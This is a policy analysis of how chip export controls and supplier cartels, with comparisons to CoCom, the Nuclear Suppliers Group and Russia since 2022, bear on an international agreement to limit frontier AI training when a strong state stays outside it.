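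Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute says it introduces no new chip policies. A further declaration, signed by the United States and nine partners in November 2026, creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Pax Silica therefore doesn't oblige any member to refuse exports to anyone. CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, at least had common lists of restricted goods, though its members often fought over them.

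South Korea is vulnerable to pressure from both Washington and Beijing because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission that let those factories import American equipment without individual licenses. Beijing could retaliate against the same factories if Seoul refused to sell it memory chips.

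### What a large target can do back

A small state that can't buy chips has little to threaten its suppliers with, but China can refuse products that suppliers want to sell and hold back products they need.

About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so by that measure these chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. Several large Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese chips for running models. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import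 licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company must keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

This policy is expensive. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that some buyers, including DeepSeek, wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Beijing accepts the shortage to keep customers for Huawei. A haven could not make the same choice because it has no chip industry to protect.

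Beijing's refusal makes suppliers less tempted to sell finished chips. In the payoff example, the holdout's orders would be worth much less than $10 billion, so A and B could more easily refuse together. But Beijing can choose which suppliers to tempt. It still wants foreign lithography machines and HBM, and Chinese orders for those remain large. It may also tolerate purchases of weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that fall below the American limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

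The refusal also makes chips a weaker bargaining tool. An agreement could offer China renewed supply in return for joining, but a government that leaves 600,000 good chips in a warehouse may not value that offer much. An offer of chipmaking machines would probably be more attractive.

Beijing's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in high-performance magnets. China mines 69% of the world's supply and refines almost 90%. In 2025 Washington began requiring licenses to sell China chip-design software, one of the clearest American chokepoints. It dropped the requirement that July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back other export controls during the tariff talks that year.

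This is fairly good evidence that a large target can make even the strongest supplier give way. It also gives reason to expect retaliation to work better against a coalition than a simple comparison of losses suggests. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need magnets and get nothing from chip controls, so they have good reason to lobby against the controls. Beijing can also target one supplier at a time. If it retaliates only against the Netherlands and spares Japan, a much larger penalty is needed to keep the Dutch government complying with the controls.

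The Netherlands has already experienced a limited form of this. In 2025 Beijing blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. These were cheap, simple chips, far less advanced than those in AI data centers. Developing new refineries and suppliers for rare earths would take longer than finding new sources of simple chips. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on China to last at least another decade.

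China can also punish individual firms. When it approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. American controls later made full compliance difficult, and in September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of the approval. A firm that can't satisfy both governments will probably obey the one that can hurt it more, which for Nvidia is still Washington.

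Beijing's newest measure is less of a threat to the suppliers. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already public. ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

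The Netherlands and Japan depend on Chinese magnets far more than on Chinese AI, so these draft controls would give them little additional reason to go along with China. The controls might matter more to countries such as Malaysia and Egypt that are considering Chinese systems. They could even help an agreement, because they would give China a legal way to keep powerful models out of havens if it wanted to.

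### If the United States is the holdout

The strongest state outside an agreement could also be the United States, which depends on other countries to make its AI chips. A proposed treaty among middle powers relies partly on this dependence.

The table gives rough guesses about how soon each supplier's refusal would reduce deliveries to American data centers. These guesses are based mainly on how long each production step takes.

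| Supplier | What it could withhold | When deliveries would fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Fabrication, packaging and finished chips | At once if it held back finished chips, or after about four months if it only stopped starting new ones |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | After about two months, plus however long stocks last |
| Japan | Ultra-pure materials and chipmaking machines | When chip factories use up their stocks of materials |
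| Netherlands | New EUV machines, spare parts and service | After a year or more for new machines, sooner for service |

Taiwan could apply pressure by far the fastest. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, and a factory that doesn't get a new one can keep using the ones it has. The United States makes some chips itself, including Micron's memory and the output of TSMC's Arizona factory, but not nearly enough to replace imports.

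American developers would keep the chips they already have. If Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or a twelfth of what the rest of the world has, then the rest of the world has about 40 million. If American companies control half of those, they could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilization, or in five months with a tenth of their chips. A refusal by the suppliers would therefore not keep the United States below any limit that anyone has proposed.

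A chip cutoff would slow American AI progress. Effective compute at the frontier grows about 12.6-fold per year, but would grow only about threefold without more chips. At those rates, a year without new chips would yield roughly as much progress as five months do now. American developers could soften the slowdown, at least for a while, by moving chips from serving users to training.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that middle powers should use their leverage over the chip supply because the United States needs them to stay ahead of China. It proposes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which these countries keep supplying chips and get American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. To bargain credibly, they would have to be willing to sell their chips and machines to China instead. Forethought admits that this is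 far outside what governments would consider today.

It also warns that the United States might break the deal once it no longer needs its allies. One suggested remedy is to give allies "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if Washington cut off their access to AI. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this.

These proposals seek access to AI, and using the same leverage to limit American AI is harder. A threat to supply China would make sense if China had joined the agreement and accepted its limits. If China were also outside the agreement, carrying out the threat would restrain the United States by strengthening China.

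Dylan makes the case against such leverage. None of the former American officials interviewed for the study mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for going easy on the Netherlands, even though they all knew how important ASML was. The reason is that ASML also depends on the United States, since it makes EUV machines under an American license and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light sources in San Diego. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, the United States could cut off parts, and then finance or military protection.

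Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power to have real leverage. It must control something the leading power can't easily replace, lose less from a cutoff than the leading power does, and be able to withstand the response for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

This conclusion may not apply broadly. The negotiations concerned sales to China, so the Dutch government never threatened to withhold anything from the United States. The American officials also served an administration that cared unusually much about its allies, and the Netherlands was bargaining largely alone. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together could cut off nearly all new AI chips, which would hurt the United States far more than losing ASML's next few machines.

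But the supplier states would also find it difficult to act together. If SK Hynix refused to sell memory and Samsung did not, Samsung would take the orders. The suppliers would also need to withstand American retaliation, which looks like the weakest part of the idea. Taiwan could hurt American AI the fastest, but it probably has the least freedom to do so because it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for protection against nuclear-armed neighbors.

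The suppliers may have more success with smaller demands on Washington, which has already made concessions for cooperation. It restricted its own equipment makers in 2022 partly to win Dutch support. Allies could plausibly get access to American models, or a seat in talks about safety rules, in return for continuing to refuse to supply China. Getting the United States to stop or cap its own AI development would take a much larger threat, which the allies would have to be willing to carry out.

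## What earlier supplier cartels achieved against large and small states

Supplier countries have twice kept up joint export restrictions for decades. The United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) from 1949 to 1994 to restrict technology sales to communist countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which dates from 1975, restricts sales of the plants that make nuclear bomb material. Because CoCom was one bloc's cartel against its rival, it is the better guide to denying chips to a major power. The Soviet Union helped found the NSG, so that group shows more about denying chips to small states that serve as havens when the major powers agree.

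### CoCom and Soviet computers

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* describes how Washington got its allies to cooperate in CoCom. Their cooperation was limited because the committee's rules were not binding. During the Korean War, members also ran a separate committee with stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union, but folded it into CoCom in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that computing equipment was a particular target.

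By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union trailed the United States in every type of general-purpose computer technology. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which each country first delivered similar civilian products:

| Technology | American lead |
| --- | --- |
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance disk storage | more than 10 years |

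Allowing for quality and quantity would add at least several years to the estimated Soviet lag. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

It is much less clear that CoCom caused this lag. The CIA gave nine reasons for it, including rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information, but not export controls. In 1986 the agency put the Soviet lag in chips at eight to nine years and called the controls only "possibly" a factor, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

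Soviet industry also made poor use of what it managed to buy. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which the company stopped making that year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of capacity, reportedly because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

Cappiello (2010) gives the controls more credit in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s. Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy shaped each other and together widened the gap far more than people had expected. The CIA's findings are consistent with this, because denial can make a country's own weaknesses worse. American chipmakers raised their yields partly through mass production, which quickly exposed faults, while Soviet factories made few chips and so had fewer chances to learn. The CIA also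 thought that buying complete factories or detailed production know-how would let the Soviets temporarily narrow a particular gap. The Soviet system probably created most of the lag, and CoCom made it harder to close.

CoCom did much less to keep the Soviet Union below a fixed level. The CIA believed that the country had enough computers for its high-priority, low-volume military and civilian projects, while everyone else, including its Eastern European allies, faced shortages. The main high-priority projects that lacked adequate computers were those that needed very fast ones, such as missile defense. Training a frontier model is similar because it takes so much computing, but a government could still give one such project priority access to its chips.

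Small leaks could matter too. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, the Soviet Union obtained $17 million worth of Japanese machine tools and used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Merton thinks claims of $30 billion in damage were exaggerated, but a few machines were evidently enough to make the propellers.

The Soviet Union never caught up. CoCom outlived it by just over two years before the members disbanded it.

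### China's and India's bombs

Most of the large states that wanted nuclear weapons got them before the nuclear suppliers formed a cartel, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019), seven of the ten states that have acquired the bomb had done so by 1974. They include the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. The NSG has therefore never had to stop a major power that was starting from nothing. The closest case is Brazil, which developed its own centrifuges in the 1980s before giving up its military ambitions for mostly political reasons.

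China's nuclear program is the closest case to a complete denial of supply to a large state. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957, withdrew the promise in June 1959, and called its nuclear experts home in 1960. No other country would replace them. China tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet Union withdrew its promise.

The Soviet cutoff probably delayed China's bomb program by a few years at most. Before they left, Soviet engineers had helped to design and partly equip the plant at Lanzhou that enriched the uranium for China's first bomb. Chinese engineers then had to finish and run a plant whose design already worked. Chinese chipmakers today are in a somewhat similar position, because they already have foreign lithography machines and engineers who once worked for ASML.

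India got nuclear technology by getting suppliers to compete with one another. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans how much the Soviets could offer. They also kept Britain informed of their talks with France, and Britain responded with a better reactor design on better terms.

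The plutonium for India's 1974 test was made in a Canadian reactor and extracted from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant based on American technology. Gheorghe thinks the superpowers could have prevented such sales only by acting together, which their rivalry ruled out. Each sold to India partly because it feared the other would be less careful.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel. India kept building reactors based on the Canadian design and tested more bombs in 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its main restriction at the request of the United States. Over 34 years, the suppliers' restrictions had slowed India's nuclear power industry but had not ended its weapons program, and the suppliers relaxed them mainly because they wanted India as a partner.

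### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1976 guidelines, members would not normally sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them. Each member wrote the same rules into its own export policy, so a buyer could no longer get better terms by going elsewhere. France and West Germany at first resisted joining, but gave in to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union.

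South Korea was an early success for supplier pressure. It started looking for a quick route to a bomb in 1969, when the Nixon administration began reducing its military presence in Asia. It approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors. American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea canceled the French deal. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981.

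The cartel mattered in South Korea's case, but so did the country's dependence on the United States for money, fuel and protection. China doesn't depend nearly as much on the chip suppliers.

The results in four other states, none of which had an advanced industrial base, were mixed:

| State | Main sources of technology | Outcome | What ended the effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | Stolen European centrifuge designs and parts bought abroad | Able to build a bomb after 10 to 15 years | It succeeded |
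| North Korea | Its own plutonium reactor, later Pakistani centrifuges | First test about 20 years after the reactor started | It succeeded |
| Iraq | Foreign companies and advisers | No bomb after about 10 years of secret enrichment work | The 1991 Gulf War and inspections |
| Libya | Centrifuges from the Khan network | No bomb after about 30 years of interest | It gave up the program in 2003 |

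Pakistan's nuclear program relied partly on technology that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole from Urenco, a European enrichment company, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge research secret, but the National Security Archive notes that this could not stop Khan's theft or the technology's later spread to Iran. Even in 1960, American officials thought secrecy could contain only the latest advances, according to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

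Khan then became a supplier outside the cartel. In 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring that had sold centrifuges to at least three countries, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, so Gheorghe overstates Khan's part when he credits Pakistani technology with making North Korea a nuclear state. The centrifuges gave the country a second source of bomb material that was easier to hide.

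Gheorghe sees Iran and North Korea as exceptions, because few other buyers dared to deal with suppliers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer that did could expect punishment from the United States and the rest of the cartel. This threat would work less well against a haven that bought chips from Huawei, since Chinese trade and protection could make up for much of the punishment.

A state's size does not explain these results very well. North Korea is small and very poor, and it built nuclear weapons. Access to an outside supplier and the government's ability to manage a long technical project mattered more.

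### Kemp's case against supply controls

The view that supplier controls can restrain small states is wrong if those states can build the denied technology themselves. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, argues that they can build gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can now make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that suppliers could withhold.

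The history of 21 centrifuge programs is the main evidence. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s (MIT News, *3 Questions*). Fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in a review of the article that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help (*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*).

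The explanation is that the task stayed the same while countries became more capable. A passage from Kemp's article in Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, shows how much easier the task became once centrifuges replaced the first American method:

| | Oak Ridge, 1945 | A small centrifuge plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
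| Space | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's electricity use | One diesel generator |

Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Kemp would keep controls, which still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or to get a bomb by other methods, and can add to the troubles of a badly organized program. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mostly because of their own institutions. But Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want bombs, since security "must ultimately resort to the difficult business of politics".

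Other researchers put more weight on foreign help. States seeking the bomb rarely build their programs alone, according to Carnegie's (2010) summary of an event where Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed their books on nuclear trade. Iraq's centrifuge engineers knew that they could not make parts for a modern Western machine accurately enough, so they planned from the start to buy them, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*. Kemp can answer that a simpler machine would have been enough. But a government in a hurry may not want the simpler machine, and denying it parts can then still delay its program by years.

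Gheorghe's figures are a more serious challenge. A new state acquired the bomb about every four years up to 1974 and every eight years from 1975 to 1990. In the next 24 years, only North Korea did. If the technology was getting easier throughout, something other than technical difficulty must have held states back, and Gheorghe thinks it was the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

The timing fits, but other things also changed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and most of its members came to value it. Jenkins counts only nine members that are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. Kemp also points to countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons. The NSG can't explain their restraint, because they already had the technology.

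Both arguments can be partly right. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed the easiest route, buying a complete plant, but Kemp shows that a competent state could take a slower one. Most states that could have done so didn't want a bomb enough to try.

### States missing from the record

These cases leave out the states that never tried to build a bomb. Suppose 40 states want one, but 30 never start a program because they expect suppliers to refuse them. Of the ten that start, seven succeed. Someone who studied only those ten programs would find that denial failed 70% of the time, even though it stopped 33 of the 40 states.

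Kemp's sample consists of countries that had centrifuge programs, so it leaves out any that denial discouraged from starting one. This omission probably hides more of denial's successes against small states than against large ones, because small states are more likely to judge a program hopeless. But denial doesn't explain every country's lack of a bomb, since many had an ally's protection or didn't want nuclear weapons.

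The same uncertainty applies to AI havens. No small state has openly tried to host a frontier developer in defiance of the chip suppliers. Denial of chips may have discouraged some from trying, or perhaps none has yet had a strong reason to try, since there is no agreement to escape.

The sample includes very few large states, and all of them badly wanted the technology. A government less determined to get frontier AI than Mao was to get a bomb might give up sooner.

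### Russia since 2022

Russia has a large economy and an advanced weapons industry, but its factories can make only chips that were advanced about twenty years ago. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip sales to it. Russian buyers turned to traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. They paid more and waited longer, but they got enough chips for Russia to keep making missiles and drones. The fall in imports is hard to measure because goods that pass through third countries often appear in trade records under other buyers or descriptions.

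Many of the chips in these weapons are ordinary commercial parts sold by distributors all over the world. Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) examined covert purchases for drones used against Ukraine in *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards from Studying Supply Chains*. They stress that governments need to know who can make and supply an item, even when it is on no control list. Identifying those suppliers is very hard for a chip that also goes into washing machines, but much easier for an Nvidia server.

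Under chip controls, Russia has been able to meet small needs more easily than large ones. A drone maker can use a few boxes of chips as they arrive, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 matching H100s in one place. No Russian developer has trained a model near the frontier. The controls are probably part of the reason, although Russia has also lost many researchers and most of its foreign investment since the invasion.

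Even a fairly large economy seems to need either its own chip factories or a willing supplier. For Russia, that supplier could be China.

### How well the cases fit AI chips

The older technologies differ from AI chips in how fast they improve, how large a quantity a state needs, how visible production is and how concentrated supply is.

| | Basic centrifuges | Soviet computers | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
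| Speed of the frontier | Nearly still | Fast | Fast |
| Amount needed | Small and fixed | Small for top military projects | Large at the frontier, shrinking for a fixed level |
| Visibility | Low | Factories visible, output uncertain | High for chip factories, low for small clusters |
| Concentration of supply | Low | Moderate | Very high |

A 1960s centrifuge still makes perfectly good bomb material, but a 1960s computer soon became useless for most purposes. Soviet engineers copied American microprocessors four to seven years after the originals, so a successful copy still left them behind. AI chips improve even faster. At the doubling time of 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a gap in chip speed converts into years as follows:

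lag in years = 1.43 × log2(speed gap)

Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculate that recent changes to American export rules shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. By this formula, the lag falls from about six and a half years to a little over two and a half. Judging by the Soviet lag in microprocessors, the American controls once looked stricter than CoCom's but now look milder.

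How much material or hardware a state needs depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. About 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't grow when other countries build more bombs. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to take as much as 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. No centrifuge program needed anything on that scale. But Belfield admits the nuclear comparison would be much less useful if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed, and they are already doing so for a fixed level of capability.

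An advanced chip factory is too large to hide and cannot run without a steady supply of foreign parts, but a cluster for a 10^24 FLOP training run is still small enough to conceal.

The case for denying AI chips looks strongest on supply. Gheorghe points out that a buyer with ten suppliers who asks four at a time to bid can put together 210 different groups. A buyer with only one supplier can't play suppliers off against each other. EUV machines have a single supplier, which has hardly ever been true of nuclear technology. When buyers have alternatives, one country's restrictions mainly help its competitors. Merton cites American limits on satellite technology from 1999, which strengthened European makers. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

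CoCom is most relevant to the goal of keeping China behind the leader. Its record probably overstates how well export controls would work against China, whose technology industry is far more dynamic than the Soviet Union's was. Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, which is poor but much better than the Soviet record in microprocessors. China's nuclear weapons program is the better comparison for the goal of keeping China below a fixed level of capability, because the requirements for a bomb did not change and Chinese engineers had already received much of what they needed.

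Kemp's findings apply to small training runs, which keep getting cheaper while the chips needed for them spread around the world. A small state can't build the equivalent of TSMC with a few dozen technicians, so the findings don't apply to making chips.

The NSG's success carries over to chip controls only if Washington and Beijing cooperate. Gheorghe expects supplier cartels to be weakest when several great powers compete intensely, and thinks the world is moving in that direction. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the NSG despite their rivalry because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. If an agreement left China outside, its members would have to deny chips to havens without Beijing's help.

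## What agreements should assume about the strongest non-participant

People who draft an agreement to limit AI have to guess which states will stay out, because most of the terms depend on who they are. Members can stop large training runs and still stay far ahead if the strongest outsider is a haven with a few thousand imported chips, but the same terms could give China the lead within a year or two if it is the one outside.

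Four proposals make different assumptions about the strongest non-participant. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, both discussed earlier, are two of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests that the chip-making states negotiate a cap on computing power. The fourth is a treaty among middle powers, which are states with sizable economies but no realistic chance of leading in AI. Its targets include the United States and China.

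| Proposal | Founding members | Main limit | What outsiders face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | United States and China | No training above 10^24 FLOP, no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | No AI chips or chipmaking machines, then sanctions, then force |
| Secure Chips Agreement | United States and its allies | Safeguards set by an international agency | No large purchases of the best AI chips until they comply |
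| Chip-makers' compute cap | United States, China and other chip-making states | No training above 10^27 FLOP | No high-end chips |
| Middle-power treaty | Any states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | No development of superintelligence | Export controls, a ban on their AI services, then sanctions and economic isolation |

### The outsider each proposal has in mind

Scher and colleagues assume that the strongest outsider will be far weaker than the United States and China, which would run the coalition together. They think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two governments to persuade or pressure nearly every other state into joining.

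Losing AI chips is the mildest penalty the remaining outsiders would face. Under the draft, members also need the coalition's permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes most modern phone and server processors. Members can then impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware.

Hardly any of this would work if China were outside the agreement. The governing council would lose one of its two founding members, and the coalition would not control all the factories that make AI chips. Bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war.

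Belfield thinks an international AI agency is more likely to consist of American allies, without China, because of general US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. His agreement therefore relies on China staying behind, and he sees little sign that chip supply will become less concentrated. If it does, access to chips will stop being a reason to comply, and members will be following rules that their strongest rival ignores. The damage would be limited, though. Members would still be improving their own AI, because Belfield's safeguards mostly require developers to report, test and get approval for large training runs.

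Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. He writes that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great". His plan begins with an American pause on training runs above the cap. The United States would urge other governments to do the same and tell them that it may lift the pause if they refuse. The chip-making states would deny high-end chips to everyone else only after they had agreed, so the strongest outsider would be a state with no advanced chip factories. If China refused, the United States could drop the pause and resume racing. The plan would then restrain nobody, but the United States would have lost only time.

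The middle-power treaty assumes that both superpowers are outside it and that they need the rest of the world enough to give in. Members would agree on the penalties in advance and impose them together, so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against one member alone. As the coalition grew, each superpower could isolate the other by joining first. The drafters admit that timing is critical. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close, and expects it to bring total victory, may accept even complete economic isolation for a few years. The members would then have given up much of their trade without stopping that superpower.

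### Finke's four-month notice

Finke assumes a more favorable case, in which China and all the NATO states have signed. Some states remain outside, with "much less but non-negligible" ability to develop frontier AI. The members can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

To consider how such an agreement would end, Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single state can leave. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax them. A member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

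Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario involving a state outside the agreement that had been far behind. If that state got enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data center for them, members would want to be free of the cap before the data center was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Almost three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

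Finke thinks members might have legal grounds to leave an agreement, even one without a withdrawal clause, if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal in rare cases, when an unforeseen fundamental change removes an essential basis of a state's consent.

The strongest outsider could be a former member. Scher and colleagues worry that a state will join, build up its chip industry with the coalition's help, and then leave to race ahead on AI. They would therefore require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its chipmaking machines.

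Twelve months would give everyone else more warning, but a major power that had decided to race seems unlikely to hand over its data centers first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Finke, however, worries that a state becomes more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of its freedom.

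Four months looks too long if the outsider is China, which already has large data centers and wouldn't have to build one. It is also too long if members notice the construction late, since finding a half-built site would leave them two months. Finke's four months also depends on construction not getting faster.

A sensible compromise would be a long notice period for leaving and a quicker joint procedure for dealing with an outsider. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes something similar. The head of its technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block it.

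### An outsider whose compute doubles every year

A worked example shows what is wrong with letting members raise their cap to stay ahead of a growing outsider.

Suppose members cap their training runs at 10^27 FLOP. The strongest outsider can manage a tenth of that, 10^26. Its computing power doubles every year, and its training methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows sixfold. Suppose also that dangerous capabilities take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Then:

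years until the outsider reaches the dangerous level = log(10^28 / 10^26) / log(6) ≈ 2.6

The table shows the largest training run on each side, converted into FLOP at today's efficiency.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 10^28 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.6 years |
| Members, fixed cap, research banned | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | Never |
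| Members, fixed cap, research continues | 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.1 years |
| Members, cap kept at ten times the outsider's largest run | 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.3 years |

If members raise the cap to protect their lead, they reach the dangerous level in half the time the outsider would have taken. Raising it makes sense only if they fear the outsider much more than they fear the technology. If they made the agreement because they fear the technology, they should not raise the cap as the outsider advances.

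A fixed cap doesn't solve the problem either. If members allow research, they cross the dangerous level after about two years without breaking any rule. If they ban it, they stay below that level, but the outsider overtakes them after about 15 months.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to offset improvements in methods. To keep members' models at the same level, the agency would have to divide the cap by three each year. After about 15 months, the cap would be below the outsider's actual runs, which members' governments would find very hard to defend at home.

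So most of the response has to slow the outsider down. If suppliers froze its computing power from the start, only its methods would improve, and it would reach the dangerous level after 4.2 years instead of 2.6. If members also kept their research secret, and this limited the improvement in the outsider's methods to twofold a year, it would take 6.6 years. Secrecy without the freeze would delay it only to 3.3 years. The freeze alone therefore gains 1.6 years and secrecy alone gains 0.7, while the two together gain about four.

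These numbers also show how early members have to react. If they need a certain time to respond, they should start when the outsider reaches this level:

alarm level = dangerous level / (yearly growth ^ response time in years)

With sixfold annual growth, members who can respond in four months can wait until the outsider is at 55% of the dangerous level. Members who need twelve months must act when it is at 17%, about a year and a half into this example. At that point the outsider's best models would still look unimpressive, and many people would call the response an overreaction.

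China is much stronger than the outsider in this example. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 chip output could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about eleven months. A cautious drafter should therefore assume that China can already match any cap anyone has seriously proposed if it stays out.

### Whose ratification should count

Treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them, and which states ratify can determine whether the treaty achieves anything. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and still has not taken effect. This requirement keeps the treaty from taking effect without the states that matter, but it also lets any one of them block it for everyone else.

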